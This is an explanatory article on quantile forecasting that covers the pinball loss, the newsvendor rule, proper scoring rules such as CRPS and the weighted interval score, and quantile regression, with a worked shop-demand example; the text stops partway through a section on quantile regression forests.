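# Quantile forecasting: estimating several quantiles of a future distribution

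## What a quantile forecast says

Quantile forecasting is a form of probabilistic forecasting, which assigns probabilities to the possible values of a future quantity. A point forecast gives a single number, such as 55 units of demand tomorrow. A quantile forecast gives a value and the probability that the outcome will be at or below it, such as a 90% probability that demand will be at most 68 units. Forecasters usually issue several quantiles together, for instance at 10%, 50% and 90%, to show a middle value and how far the outcome might be from it on each side.

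Quantile forecasting suits people who must make a decision before they know the outcome, and who need to know more than the average outcome to make it. *Beyond Point Forecasts* (Besher, Pathak and colleagues, 2026), a survey of probabilistic methods, mentions hospital planners who need to know how high case numbers might go, grid operators who balance supply against demand, financial risk managers who care about the worst losses, and flood forecasters.

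### Definitions and a worked example

Write Y for the future quantity. The predictive distribution is the full set of probabilities that a forecaster assigns to the possible values of Y, given what the forecaster knows now. Two functions describe it. The cumulative distribution function, F, takes a value y and returns the probability that Y will turn out no larger:

F(y) = P(Y ≤ y)

The quantile function, Q, runs the other way. It takes a probability τ between 0 and 1, the quantile level, and returns a value:

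Q(τ) = the smallest y for which F(y) ≥ τ

A quantile forecast is an estimate of Q(τ) at some chosen level. Suppose a shop's demand tomorrow has ten equally likely values. F then rises by 0.1 at each of them:

| Demand y | 42 | 45 | 47 | 49 | 50 | 52 | 55 | 60 | 68 | 85 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| F(y) | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1.0 |

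Reading the table from bottom to top gives the quantiles. The 0.1 quantile is 42, the 0.5 quantile (the median) is 50, and the 0.9 quantile is 68. The mean is 55.3.

The definition specifies "the smallest y" because more than one number can qualify. Half of the outcomes lie at or below 50, but half also lie at or below 51 or 51.9, so any of these numbers could serve as the median. Koenker's 2005 textbook, *Quantile Regression*, follows the convention of taking the smallest. If a level falls between two steps of F, the quantile is the next value up. For example, the 0.25 quantile of demand is 47, although the probability of a demand at or below 47 is 0.3. The mismatch grows when there are fewer possible values. Arellano's *Quantile methods* (2009) gives the example of a variable that takes the values 1 to 5 with equal probability. Its 0.25 quantile is 2, yet 40% of the outcomes lie at or below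 2. The mismatch disappears for a continuous quantity such as temperature.

A prediction interval is the range between two quantile forecasts. The 0.1 and 0.9 quantiles bound a central 80% interval, since 10% of the probability lies below the lower one and 10% above the upper one. This is exact only for continuous quantities. In the demand example, the interval from 42 to 68 holds nine of the ten outcomes, all but 85, because the lowest outcome, 42, is on the boundary and counts as inside. The same effect appears when intervals are checked against sales counts or other whole numbers, and it does not mean the forecast is wrong.

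The horizon is the number of time steps ahead that a forecast reaches. Each step has its own predictive distribution, so a shop that wants three quantile levels for each of the next seven days needs 21 numbers. Pinson (2013, *Wind Energy*) describes the Scandinavian electricity market, where trading for the next day closes 12 hours before delivery begins, and a wind producer needs a separate forecast for every hour from 13 to 37 hours ahead.

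### What a single number hides

The mean of 55.3 can mislead as a summary of tomorrow's demand, because seven of the ten outcomes lie below it. The value 85 pulls the mean up; the other nine average 52. The quantiles show this skew, with the 0.1 quantile 8 units below the median and the 0.9 quantile 18 units above it. A surprise on the high side is therefore likely to be larger than one on the low side.

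Quantiles and the mean also react differently to extreme values. If the top outcome were 185 instead of 85, the mean would jump to 65.3, but the quantiles at 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 would not change. Koenker (2017), in *Quantile regression 40 years on*, calls quantiles local because probability can move around above the median without changing the median. One freak day in the records will therefore not distort the median, but the 0.9 quantile doesn't show whether the worst day would bring 85 customers or 185. A user who cares about that day needs a higher level, such as 0.99.

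A point forecast also doesn't show how uncertainty changes from day to day. Suppose the ten equally likely values for the day after tomorrow are 53, 54, 54, 55, 55, 55, 56, 56, 57 and 58. Their mean is again 55.3, but the 0.1 and 0.9 quantiles are now 53 and 57. A shop could safely order close to the mean for that day, but not for tomorrow, when the range is 42 to 68.

The distribution of wind power output changes in width and shape with the level of the forecast, because output cannot go below zero or much above capacity. Pinson compares hourly wind speed with hourly output over six months of 2002 at the Klim wind farm in Denmark, which has a capacity of 21 megawatts. At a measured wind of 5 metres per second, output ranged from 0 to 7 megawatts, and at 10 metres per second it ranged from 6 to 15. Below about 4 metres per second the turbines produce nothing, and above 16 they run at a nearly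 constant maximum until they shut down for safety at 25. The uncertainty also depends on the weather, since some spells are harder to predict than others.

A common shortcut is to put a band of fixed width around a point forecast, typically a multiple of the standard deviation of past errors. This is easy to compute, and Besher and colleagues describe it as an early standard approach. It assumes that the errors are independent and that their spread never changes. They note that in epidemic forecasting, those assumptions led to badly miscalibrated intervals (the stated probabilities did not match how often outcomes fell inside), especially for forecasts several steps ahead. For the shop, such a band would be equally wide on both days.

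### Four ways to express a predictive distribution

A predictive distribution is a function, and a model has to output it as a finite set of numbers. *Evaluating Uncertainty Calibration in Probabilistic Time Series Foundation Models* (2026) sorts pretrained forecasting models, which train on many time series and then forecast new ones without further training, into four groups by how they do this. The same four forms apply to forecasting models generally:

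- A parametric density. The modeller picks a family of curves in advance, and the model outputs the parameters of one member. For tomorrow's demand a Gaussian (the normal bell curve) would need two numbers, a mean of 55.3 and a standard deviation of 12.2. The pretrained model Lag-Llama uses the Student's t family, which resembles the Gaussian but gives extreme values more probability.
- Probabilities for bins. The modeller cuts the range of values into intervals, and the model outputs a probability for each. With bins ten units wide, demand above 40 and up to 50 gets 0.5, the next bin 0.3, the bin up to 70 gets 0.1, and the bin from 80 to 90 gets the last 0.1. Chronos-T5 works this way.
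- Quantiles. The model directly outputs the values at a list of levels, here 42, 50 and 68 at levels 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9. TimesFM and Chronos-Bolt are two of the many recent models that do so.
- Simulated samples. The model generates many possible futures, and the user estimates any probability by counting how many of them fall below a given value. Sundial is an example.

Converting a forecast from one form to another loses some information. The bins above cannot distinguish a demand of 42 from one of 49. Three quantiles don't show how the probability is spread between 50 and 68, or above 68. Samples give only approximate probabilities, and more accuracy takes more computation. But when a model simulates whole paths through the week, each path shows how the days move together, which helps with planning. A separate list of quantiles for each day doesn't show whether a busy Monday makes a busy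 Tuesday more likely. Pinson makes this point for electricity, where decisions that link several hours or places require simulated paths because quantiles for each hour alone are not enough.

### Why forecasters choose quantiles

*EngressionTS* (2026), a paper on probabilistic forecasting with neural networks, describes quantile regression as a way to estimate selected quantiles without any distributional assumption, and contrasts it with models that fix a family first. A poorly chosen family can give inaccurate quantiles. In the demand example, a Gaussian with the right mean and standard deviation puts the 0.1 quantile at 39.6, lower than any value that can occur, the median at 55.3, which is five units too high, and the 0.9 quantile at 71.0.

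Adler, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested how much this matters in practice in *Beyond Accuracy*. They took five pretrained models, kept the body of each, and trained four interchangeable output layers on the same data, one each for quantiles, a Gaussian, a Student's t and a mixture of several families. They then forecast six collections of series, including shop sales, blood glucose and crime, and counted how often the outcomes fell at or below the forecast quantiles at the nine levels from 0.1 to 0.9. The Gaussian layers did significantly worse. Their intervals were consistently too wide, so more outcomes fell inside them than the stated probability implied. The other three layers performed about the same.

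This is stronger evidence against the Gaussian than for quantiles. A sufficiently flexible family of distributions does just as well, at least between the levels 0.1 and 0.9, the only range in the main comparison. With a quantile layer, the modeller doesn't have to choose a family, which may not be possible to do well for each of thousands of different series.

A smaller advantage of quantiles is that they are easy to convert between scales. Forecasters often model the logarithm of demand to reduce the influence of large values. Arellano shows that for any function that never decreases, the quantile of the transformed variable equals the transformed quantile. So the median of log demand converts back to exactly 50. The mean generally doesn't convert back this way. Averaging the ten logarithms and converting back gives 54.1, not 55.3.

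The other main attraction is that many decisions call for one particular quantile. Say the shop loses 3 euros for every unit it runs short and 1 euro for every unit left over. It has 55 units in stock and considers one more. That unit sells with probability 0.3 (if demand is 60, 68 or 85) and saves 3 euros, and it stays on the shelf with probability 0.7 and costs 1 euro. The expected gain is 0.9 − 0.7 = 0.2 euros, so the shop should order it. The same sum holds for every unit up to the 60th. The 61st sells with probability only 0.2, and its expected gain is 0.6 − 0.8 = −0.2 euros. The best stock is therefore 60, which is the 0.75 quantile. Koenker gives the general result for this 3-to-1 case, the 75th percentile, whatever the distribution looks like. For other costs the level is

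τ = cost of a unit short / (cost of a unit short + cost of a unit left over)

Operations researchers know this as the newsvendor problem. The mean plays no part in the answer.

Pinson applies the rule to a wind producer who has to sell tomorrow's electricity today. If the farm delivers more than the producer sold, each surplus unit earns less than the agreed price. If it delivers less, the producer has to make up the difference at a higher price. The offer with the highest expected revenue is again a quantile of the predictive distribution. When a missing unit costs three times as much as a surplus one, the producer should offer the 0.25 quantile, a cautious offer. These penalties change from hour to hour, and the best quantile level changes with them, so a forecast that gives only the 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 quantiles may not include the one the producer needs.

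The rule holds only if costs grow in proportion to the miss, the producer is too small to move the price, and the producer can treat each hour separately. It also requires a forecast of the quantity that determines the costs. For a grid operator setting reserve capacity, that quantity is the total imbalance from wind, demand and power plant failures. The best reserve corresponds to a quantile of that total, but Pinson warns that it would be difficult to link it to any specific quantile of the wind forecast.

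### The origin in quantile regression

Sorting a list of past demands gives its quantiles, but a forecaster wants quantiles that shift with the weekday, the temperature or yesterday's sales. Quantile regression, introduced in *Regression Quantiles* (Bassett and Koenker, 1978), estimates these.

Their starting point was that one can find a quantile without sorting anything. The τ quantile of a list is the number that minimises a sum of errors in which misses above and below carry different weights (the pinball loss). Once the quantile is the solution to a minimisation problem, a formula can take the place of the single number. With one explanatory variable x, such as temperature, the formula is a straight line:

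Q(τ | x) = a(τ) + b(τ) · x

The intercept a and the slope b can differ between levels. Suppose the slope is 1 unit of demand per degree at level 0.1 and 2 units per degree at level 0.9. The interval between the two quantiles then widens by one unit with each extra degree, so demand on hot days is both higher and harder to predict. If temperature shifted the whole distribution without stretching it, the slopes would be equal at all levels. Ordinary least squares regression fits a single line, for the mean, so it cannot distinguish these two cases.

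Koenker recalls that a property of the fitted lines encouraged the two of them. As long as the formula contains an intercept, a line for level τ leaves about a fraction τ of the observations below it. With n observations and p coefficients, and barring coincidences in the data, the number strictly below the line is between τn − p and τn. For 1,000 past days, two coefficients and a level of 0.9, that means between 898 and 900 days. This holds for the data used in the fit but is not guaranteed for the next 1,000 days.

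The special case of the median is far older. In the eighteenth century Boscovich wanted to know how flattened the earth is, so he fitted a line to five measurements of the length of a degree of latitude. He minimised the sum of absolute errors while requiring the errors to sum to zero. Laplace studied the procedure, and Edgeworth dropped the requirement in 1888. The computations stayed awkward until the 1950s, when researchers recognised the problem as a linear program, which computers can solve efficiently. As far as Koenker knows, nobody before the 1970s thought it worthwhile to fit regression lines for quantiles other than the median.

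Quantile regression was not originally intended for forecasting. The 1978 abstract emphasizes robustness, reporting that some of the new estimators came close to least squares when errors were Gaussian and did much better for a wide range of other error distributions. Koenker and Hallock (2001), in *Quantile Regression*, an introduction for economists, illustrate the method with executive pay, food spending and the birthweight of babies. The method can also be used for forecasting, because the explanatory variables can be anything known at the time of the forecast, including earlier values of the series. Koenker describes quantile autoregressions, in which each quantile of the next value is a linear function of the last few values, with coefficients that may differ by quantile level. An unusually busy day can then raise tomorrow's 0.9 quantile more than tomorrow's median.

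## The pinball loss and the scores built from it

Quantile regression finds its lines by minimising an error measure that charges different prices for misses above and below the forecast. Write q for the quantile forecast at level τ and y for the outcome. The pinball loss is

L(y, q) = τ · (y − q) if y is above q

L(y, q) = (1 − τ) · (q − y) if y is at or below q

At level 0.9, the pinball loss is 0.9 for each unit of demand above the forecast and 0.1 for each unit below it. With a forecast of 68, a demand of 85 gives a loss of 0.9 × 17 = 15.3, and a demand of 50 gives a loss of 0.1 × 18 = 1.8. At level 0.5, the loss is half the absolute error. The pinball loss, also called the check loss, tick loss or lin-lin loss, grows in proportion to the error, so outliers affect it less than they affect squared error (Chi, Fan and colleagues, 2025, *Macroeconomic Forecasting and Machine Learning*).

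### Why the minimum is a quantile

Suppose a forecaster raises q by a tiny amount d. If the outcome turns out above q, which happens with probability 1 − F(q), the miss shrinks and the loss falls by τ · d. If the outcome turns out at or below q, which happens with probability F(q), the miss grows and the loss rises by (1 − τ) · d. The slope of the expected loss is therefore

(1 − τ) · F(q) − τ · (1 − F(q)) = F(q) − τ

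The slope of the expected loss is negative while F(q) is below τ, so raising the forecast lowers the loss, and it is positive once F(q) exceeds τ. The minimum is therefore where F crosses τ, which is the definition of the τ quantile. Since F never decreases, neither does the slope, so a search cannot get stuck in a false minimum.

In the demand example, F is 0.7 just below 60 and 0.8 from 60 on. At level 0.75, the slope of the expected loss therefore jumps from −0.05 to +0.05 at 60, and the minimum is exactly there. At level 0.9, the slope is zero between 68 and 85 because F equals 0.9 there, so every value from 68 to 85 gives the same minimum expected loss, 2.97. By convention, the 0.9 quantile is the smallest of these values, 68. When data are thin in the upper tail, two models can issue very different 0.9 quantiles and get nearly the same score.

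### Learning from one outcome per forecast

A shop observes only one demand figure for a given Tuesday, never the whole distribution. It can still estimate a quantile, because the pinball loss needs only the forecast and the outcome, and the errors balance over many days. At level 0.9, each day with demand above the forecast pushes the forecast up with a weight of 0.9, and each day with demand below pushes it down with a weight of 0.1. These effects cancel when there are nine days below the forecast for each day above.

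The same reasoning applies when the forecast depends on the weekday or the temperature. The expected loss over all days is an average of the expected losses under each set of conditions, so a model that gives the right quantile under every set also minimises the overall expected loss. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, prove the corresponding result for scores of whole distributions and compare it to how minimising squared error in a regression gives the conditional mean.

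The model's inputs must distinguish the conditions, though. Suppose Saturdays are busy but the model has no weekday input. Its 0.9 forecast can be above the outcome on 90% of all days, while being above it on nearly all Mondays and far fewer than 90% of Saturdays. The Saturday forecast is then too low, even though the training loss is as low as that model can make it.

### The newsvendor rule

The newsvendor rule follows from the same loss. With the shop's costs of 3 euros for a unit short and 1 euro for a unit left over, an order costs

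3 · (units short) + 1 · (units left over) = 4 · [0.75 · (units short) + 0.25 · (units left over)]

The bracket is the pinball loss at level 0.75. Multiplying by 4 doesn't move the minimum, so the best order is again the 0.75 quantile. *Survey of Data-driven Newsvendor* (2024) calls this level the critical quantile. A forecast's average pinball loss at 0.75, times 4 (the sum of the two unit costs), is the shop's average cost in euros per day from ordering by that forecast.

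Here is the average over the ten equally likely demands:

| Order | Average units short | Average units left over | Average cost (euros) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50 (median) | 7.0 | 1.7 | 22.7 |
| 55.3 (mean) | 4.71 | 4.71 | 18.84 |
| 60 (0.75 quantile) | 3.3 | 8.0 | 17.9 |
| 68 (0.9 quantile) | 1.7 | 14.4 | 19.5 |

Ordering the mean makes shortages and leftovers equal on average, which is sensible only if they cost the same. Here, ordering the mean costs about 5% more than the best order, and ordering the median costs 27% more. The mean does this well only because the one very busy day pulls it up towards the 0.75 quantile. The day after is quieter, with demands between 53 and 58 and the same mean. Ordering its 0.75 quantile, 56, costs 1.90 euros on average, while ordering the mean costs 2.32 euros, 22% more.

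All of this assumes that the records contain demand, but most shops record sales, which stop when the shelf is empty. Suppose the shop has always stocked 55 units. The days with demand of 60, 68 and 85 are then all recorded as 55, and the 0.75 quantile of the records is 55 instead of 60. A model that minimises the pinball loss on these records will never recommend more than 55, however much data it gets. Quantiles up to level 0.7 are still correct. *The Data-Driven Censored Newsvendor Problem* (2024) uses the term "observable boundary" for the limit of what past stock levels could reveal about demand, and shows that this boundary plays a key role in learning the best order.

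### Fitting the lines with a linear programme

For a straight line a + b · x, the task is to find the a and b with the smallest total pinball loss over the past days. The loss has a kink at zero, so the calculus that solves least squares in one step doesn't apply. *Fair quantile regression* (2019) sets out the standard way round this. For each day i, split the miss into a part above the line, uᵢ, and a part below it, vᵢ, and then solve:

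minimise the sum over all days of τ · uᵢ + (1 − τ) · vᵢ

subject to yᵢ = a + b · xᵢ + uᵢ − vᵢ, with uᵢ ≥ 0 and vᵢ ≥ 0

The constraints allow both parts to be positive on the same day, but this can't happen at the minimum, because each unit subtracted from both lowers the objective by τ + (1 − τ) = 1 and leaves the equation intact. The objective and constraints are now linear, and the kink is gone. For 1,000 days the programme has 2,002 unknowns and 1,000 equations, which is small for modern software.

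A linear programme has its optimum at a corner of the region its constraints allow. Here a corner is a line that passes exactly through two observations, one for each coefficient. With only an intercept, the line passes through one observation, which is the sample quantile.

*Fast Algorithms for the Quantile Regression Process* (2019) describes two families of solvers. Versions of the simplex method are relatively efficient, and interior-point methods start inside the region and move towards its boundary. The paper also gives the condition that, for every explanatory variable x, the sum over days of x · (τ − 1 if y is at or below the fitted line, τ otherwise) must be close to zero. For the intercept, this means that a share of about τ of all days lies below the line. For a variable that is 1 on Saturdays and 0 otherwise, it means that a share of about τ of the Saturdays does, so adding this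 variable fixes the problem described above.

A neural network isn't linear in its parameters, so it has to be trained in small steps that follow the slope of the loss. Chi and colleagues train networks this way to forecast the unemployment rate one month ahead from a large set of economic and financial predictors. In their tests, a penalty on large parameters was essential to prevent overfitting, and nonlinear networks improved only slightly on linear quantile models.

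### Why extreme levels are hard to estimate

The sample quantile from n independent observations has a variance of roughly

τ(1 − τ) / (n · f(q)²)

where f(q) is the density of the outcomes at the quantile, meaning how much probability there is per unit. The formula has two steps. The share of observations that fall below the true quantile varies from sample to sample with variance τ(1 − τ)/n. To turn an error in probability into an error in units of demand, one divides by the density. Where observations are sparse, a small error in probability is a long way in units.

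The numerator shrinks towards the extremes, which would reduce the variance, but the squared density shrinks much faster. The table gives the standard error (the square root of the variance) for 1,000 observations from a Gaussian and from a Student's t with three degrees of freedom, which has much fatter tails. Both distributions have a standard deviation of 10 units.

| Level | Gaussian | Student's t |
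| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.54 | 0.53 |
| 0.99 | 1.2 | 3.1 |
| 0.999 | 3.0 | 20 |

The last row has the right direction but is only a rough guide, because the formula is a large-sample approximation and we expect a single observation above that level. *Tail models and the statistical limit of accuracy in risk assessment* (2019) computes the finite-sample error for 50 to 1,000 data points and finds that both the bias and variance of the estimated quantile grow as the tail gets fatter.

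With only 100 observations, the estimate of the 0.999 quantile is just the largest observation. A more flexible model can't help, because the data contain nothing further out, but an assumption about the shape of the tail can. *Tail-Calibrated Estimation of Extreme Quantile Treatment Effects* (2026) uses extreme value theory, which describes how tails behave far out, to combine information from neighbouring quantile levels. This keeps the variance finite where the variance of the plain sample quantile grows without limit. The accuracy of the estimate then depends on the assumption. In a regression, the problem is worse than the table suggests, because the effective sample size is closer to the number of past days that resemble the one being forecast than to all 1,000.

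### Proper scores

The pinball loss also serves to judge forecasts after the event. For that purpose a score should not reward a forecaster for saying something other than what they believe. Let S(P, y) be the penalty for issuing the predictive distribution P when the outcome is y, and suppose that the outcome really follows the distribution G. The score is proper if the expected penalty is never lower for any P than for G itself:

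expected S(G, y) ≤ expected S(P, y) for every P, when y follows G

A scoring rule is strictly proper if only the true distribution G minimizes the expected score. Waghmare and Ziegel trace the idea to Brier, who in 1950 looked for a way to score probability forecasts so that a dishonest forecaster could not "play" the score.

Forecasters can game coverage. Someone judged only on whether 80% of outcomes fall inside their 80% intervals can achieve perfect coverage with useless forecasts by issuing an absurdly wide interval on four days out of five and one far too high to contain the outcome on the fifth. *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format* (Bracher, Ray and colleagues, 2021) describes a less obvious case in FluSight, the influenza forecasting challenge of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Until the 2018/2019 season, its score gave credit for probability placed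 near the observed value as well as on it. Practitioners found this easier to interpret, but the score was improper.

The slope argument shows that the pinball loss at one level is proper. It is not strictly proper, because all distributions with the same 0.9 quantile get the same score at level 0.9. Telling them apart requires scoring more levels, and an average of proper scores is also proper.

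### CRPS as an average over all levels

The continuous ranked probability score, CRPS, compares the whole forecast distribution with the outcome. Its usual definition uses thresholds. At each threshold x, the forecast gives a probability F(x) that the outcome will be at or below x, and afterwards this is either true (1) or false (0). CRPS adds up the squared differences over all thresholds:

CRPS(F, y) = ∫ (F(x) − 1{y ≤ x})² dx

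The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) is strictly proper among distributions with a finite mean. It equals twice the pinball loss averaged over all quantile levels, which can be proved in a few lines starting from the integral of the pinball loss over τ from 0 to 1.

Consider the levels whose quantile Q(τ) lies above the outcome y. Each has a loss of (1 − τ) times the distance from y to Q(τ). Cut that distance into small steps dx. A step at some x above y counts for every level whose quantile is beyond x, which means every τ above F(x). Adding up 1 − τ over those levels gives

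∫ from F(x) to 1 of (1 − τ) dτ = (1 − F(x))² / 2

A step at some x below y counts for every level whose quantile is at or below x, which means every τ up to F(x), and each of these charges τ. Their sum is F(x)² / 2. Adding the steps on both sides gives

∫ L(y, Q(τ)) dτ = ½ · [ ∫ below y of F(x)² dx + ∫ above y of (1 − F(x))² dx ] = ½ · CRPS(F, y)

If demand turns out to be 60, the thresholds below 60 contribute 4.48 to the CRPS of the ten-value forecast and those above contribute 0.49, for a total of 4.97 units. CRPS reduces to the absolute error for a point forecast, so the two kinds of forecast can be compared directly. On this day, the point forecast of 55.3 would have done slightly better, with an error of 4.7. But the distribution does better when averaged over the ten possible outcomes, scoring 6.33 against 8.7 for the best point forecast, the median.

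Gouttes, Rasul and colleagues (2021), in *Probabilistic Time Series Forecasting with Implicit Quantile Networks*, train with the quantile form by drawing a random quantile level for each observation and computing the pinball loss at that level. A third form of CRPS, suited to simulated samples, is the average distance between a sample and the outcome minus half the average distance between two samples. CRPS is so common in weather services partly because this form works with the sets of simulations they use.

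### The weighted interval score

Many forecasters publish a handful of intervals and no full distribution. The interval score judges one of them. For a central interval from l to u that should contain the outcome with probability 1 − α, it is

IS = (u − l) + (2/α) · (l − y, if y is below l) + (2/α) · (y − u, if y is above u)

The interval score, for which lower is better, is the interval's width plus a penalty when the outcome falls outside, proportional to its distance from the nearer endpoint. For the 80% interval from 42 to 68, α is 0.2 and the penalty is 10 per unit, so a demand of 60 gives a score of 26 and a demand of 85 gives 26 + 10 × 17 = 196. The penalty per unit is larger for intervals with higher stated coverage, since a miss should be rarer. The score equals 2/α times the sum of the two endpoints' pinball losses, so it is proper too.

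The weighted interval score combines K such intervals with the median m:

WIS = [ ½ · |y − m| + Σ (αₖ/2) · ISₖ ] / (K + ½)

With these weights, which Bracher and colleagues recommend, WIS is exactly twice the average pinball loss over its 2K + 1 quantiles. In this example, WIS is close to the CRPS even with only three quantiles, the median of 50 and the two ends of the 80% interval. For a demand of 85, WIS is (17.5 + 19.6)/1.5 = 24.7 and the CRPS is 23.4. For a demand of 60, WIS is 5.07 and the CRPS is 4.97.

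Teams in the COVID-19 Forecast Hub, which collected forecasts of US cases, hospitalisations and deaths, submitted 23 quantiles, from 0.01 to 0.99. Several of these levels are close together in the tails, so WIS computed from them puts slightly more weight on the tails than CRPS does. Bracher and colleagues compared the two scores on 26 influenza models from the 2016/2017 FluSight season and found almost perfect agreement. They also used the separate terms of WIS to explain why models scored differently. Two of the models issued intervals of similar width, but one averaged a score of 0.25 percentage points and the other 0.35, and nearly all of the gap came from penalties for outcomes outside the intervals.

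### Comparing series of different size

Pinball loss, CRPS and WIS are all in the units of the outcome, so if a retailer averages them over its products, the products that sell in the thousands dominate the result. Bracher and colleagues defend this property for epidemics because they think forecasting 200 deaths when 400 occur should count for more than forecasting 2 when 4 occur. The same property is a drawback for a retailer who wants to know whether a method works across its whole product range.

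Scale dependence also distorts comparisons when forecasters skip tasks. In *Asymmetric Penalties Underlie Proper Loss Functions in Probabilistic Forecasting*, Buchweitz, Romano and Tibshirani (2025) describe two people who issue equally good forecasts, but one skips the task with the large numbers and so gets a better average CRPS. Such gaps are common. Buchweitz et al. note that in one evaluation of Covid-19 death forecasts, only 28 of 71 teams submitted full forecasts for at least 60% of the weeks.

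The scaled pinball loss deals with the size problem by dividing by a typical movement of the series:

scaled loss = (average pinball loss over the forecast period) / (average absolute change from one step to the next in the past data)

Dividing the average loss by the usual daily change puts products of different sizes on the same scale. A product with an average loss of 2 units that usually moves by 8 units a day scores 0.25, and so does one with a loss of 200 that usually moves by 800. The M5 retail competition used a weighted version of this score over nine quantile levels. The divisor is known before the outcome, so it acts as a constant and the score stays proper. Dividing by the outcome, as percentage errors do, changes which forecast is best. If a series hardly ever moves, such as the sales of a product that sells once a month, the divisor is close to zero and one ordinary miss can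 produce a very large score.

### Which errors a score forgives

A forecaster who knew the true distribution would rank first in the long run under every proper score, but no forecaster knows it. Waghmare and Ziegel stress that different proper scores can rank imperfect forecasters differently even with unlimited data, and that no choice of score avoids this.

The main alternative to CRPS is the logarithmic score, which is minus the logarithm of the density that the forecast gave to the observed value. Bracher and colleagues compare two forecasts for a count that turns out to be 190. Forecast A has a mean of 60 and a standard deviation of 31, and forecast B has a mean of 80 and a standard deviation of about 27. A has the better log score (9.37 against 9.69, where lower is better) because its wider spread makes 190 a little less implausible, but B has the better WIS (87.8 against 103.9, again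 lower is better) because its quantiles are nearer to 190. If the count were hospital beds needed, B would have led to better preparation, though both forecasts were far too low.

Buchweitz and colleagues study the pattern behind such disagreements. Their main theorem is that, among forecasts with the right shape but the wrong spread, one that is too wide by some factor always scores worse under CRPS than one that is too narrow by the same factor. Under the log score, the narrow forecast scores worse for the Gaussian and several other common families. The table shows how much each forecast adds to the score of a perfect one when the outcome is Gaussian with a standard deviation of 10.

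| Forecast standard deviation | Added CRPS | Added log score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 20 (twice too wide) | 0.92 | 0.32 |
| 5 (half as wide as it should be) | 0.46 | 0.81 |

The pattern in the CRPS column has a short proof. The added CRPS is the integral of the squared difference between the two cumulative distribution functions, so swapping forecast and truth leaves it unchanged. A forecast width of 20 when the true width is 10 therefore adds as much CRPS as a forecast width of 10 when the true width is 20. The second case is the half-width error with all units doubled, which doubles the added CRPS. This argument doesn't apply to the log score because it has no units. Which error the log score penalizes more depends on the family. The order reverses for the inverse gamma family, and the two penalties are equal for the Cauchy.

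The authors then looked for the effect in real forecasts:

- For Covid-19 deaths they took weekly forecasts for US states, one to four weeks ahead, from April 2020 to March 2023, and ranked ten leading teams under both scores. The four teams with the widest forecasts did at least as well under the log score as under CRPS, by two places on average. The four with the narrowest did at least as well under CRPS, by 1.75 places on average.
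- For retail sales they used the published forecasts of the 50 best M5 teams and found the same pattern.
- For temperature they took 30 climate models and compared simulated summer maxima from 1950 to 2014 with observations at 3,055 grid points, after matching the means. Where a model's spread was too wide by some factor, they made it too narrow by the same factor, and the average CRPS distance improved for all 30 models. Where it was too narrow they did the reverse, and the distance that belongs to the log score improved for all 30.

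The temperature test is the cleanest because it changes only the spread. The two rankings involve few teams, who differ in much more than width. They also required turning quantiles into densities, with straight lines between the quantiles and exponential tails beyond the outermost ones. These choices have little effect on CRPS but a large effect on the log score of an outcome in the far tail, which is why Bracher and colleagues advise against computing the log score from quantiles.

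This comparison is between forecasts that are wrong by the same factor, one twice as wide as it should be and one half as wide. If they are instead wrong by the same difference, with standard deviations of 15 and 5 when the true value is 10, the added CRPS is 0.28 for the wide forecast and 0.46 for the narrow one. CRPS therefore does not generally reward overconfidence. For a Gaussian, the log score penalizes narrow forecasts much more severely than wide ones under both comparisons.

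The asymmetry also gives forecasters a reason to shade their forecasts. Suppose someone knows the past distribution exactly but suspects that its spread will change, and considers a doubling as likely as a halving. Their true belief is a mixture of the possible distributions, but if they must report a forecast from the original family, Buchweitz and colleagues show that keeping the past spread is generally not optimal. For an exponential distribution, the optimal forecast is wider than the past distribution under both CRPS and the log score. This may look odd for CRPS given the table above, but here the forecast is fixed and the true spread varies, and the penalty is larger when the true spread turns out wider than forecast.

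The choice of score depends first on whether the forecast serves a known decision. The shop with costs of 3 and 1 should compare models by the pinball loss at 0.75 and can ignore the rest of the distribution. CRPS weights all levels equally, so it suits a forecast that serves many users with different costs. If extreme outcomes matter most, CRPS can give more weight to certain thresholds and remain proper, although Buchweitz and colleagues prove that no weighting makes it treat errors of spread and errors of location symmetrically at once. The log score suits cases where badly misjudging a single event would be very damaging, if the forecaster supplies a full density.

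The choice of score also matters for fitting. *Bayesian Stacking via Proper Scoring Rule Optimization using a Gibbs Posterior* (2025) notes that minimising CRPS is often more robust than minimising the log score, and can give sharper and better calibrated forecasts when the model family is wrong. When two models differ mainly in spread and the two scores rank them differently, the share of outcomes that fell inside each model's intervals usually shows which spread is wrong.

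## Models that estimate several quantiles at once

The shop's weekly forecast has 21 numbers, three quantile levels for each of seven days. The simplest way to get them is to fit a separate model for each number with the pinball loss. Other designs share work between levels, days or products, and the largest recent ones use a single model for any series a user supplies.

### One linear regression per level

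Quantile regression starts from a table with one row per past day. The input columns hold what the forecaster knew when the forecast was due, such as the latest sales, the weekday, the predicted temperature and planned promotions, and a final column holds the demand that followed. For each quantile level, a linear programme finds one coefficient per input column. The forecast at that level is the sum of tomorrow's inputs, each multiplied by its coefficient.

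Suppose temperature x is the only input and the fitted lines are 22 + x at level 0.1 and 18 + 2x at level 0.9. At 25 degrees the forecasts are 47 and 68 units. The lines meet at 4 degrees, and below that the 0.9 forecast is lower than the 0.1 forecast. This can happen because the two lines are fitted independently. The next section covers this problem, called quantile crossing.

The forecaster builds a separate table for each horizon, because a forecast for tomorrow can use today's sales, while for a forecast seven days ahead the latest sales figure is seven days old. Forecasting three quantile levels for each of seven days takes 21 regressions, and forecasting nine levels for every quarter-hour of the next day takes 864. Each regression is quick to fit and easy to interpret. The main weakness is that a regression adds up the separate effects of its columns. If heat raises demand more at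 weekends than on weekdays, the regression can't capture this unless the forecaster adds a column for the combination.

### Quantile regression forests

A decision tree can represent such combinations without extra columns. It splits the past days into groups, called leaves, using a series of yes-or-no tests, such as whether the day falls on a weekend and then whether it is warmer than 20 degrees. A random forest consists of hundreds of trees, each grown on a random resample of the days, with a random subset of the columns available at each split. At each split, the algorithm picks the test that brings the outcomes closest to the mean of their group.

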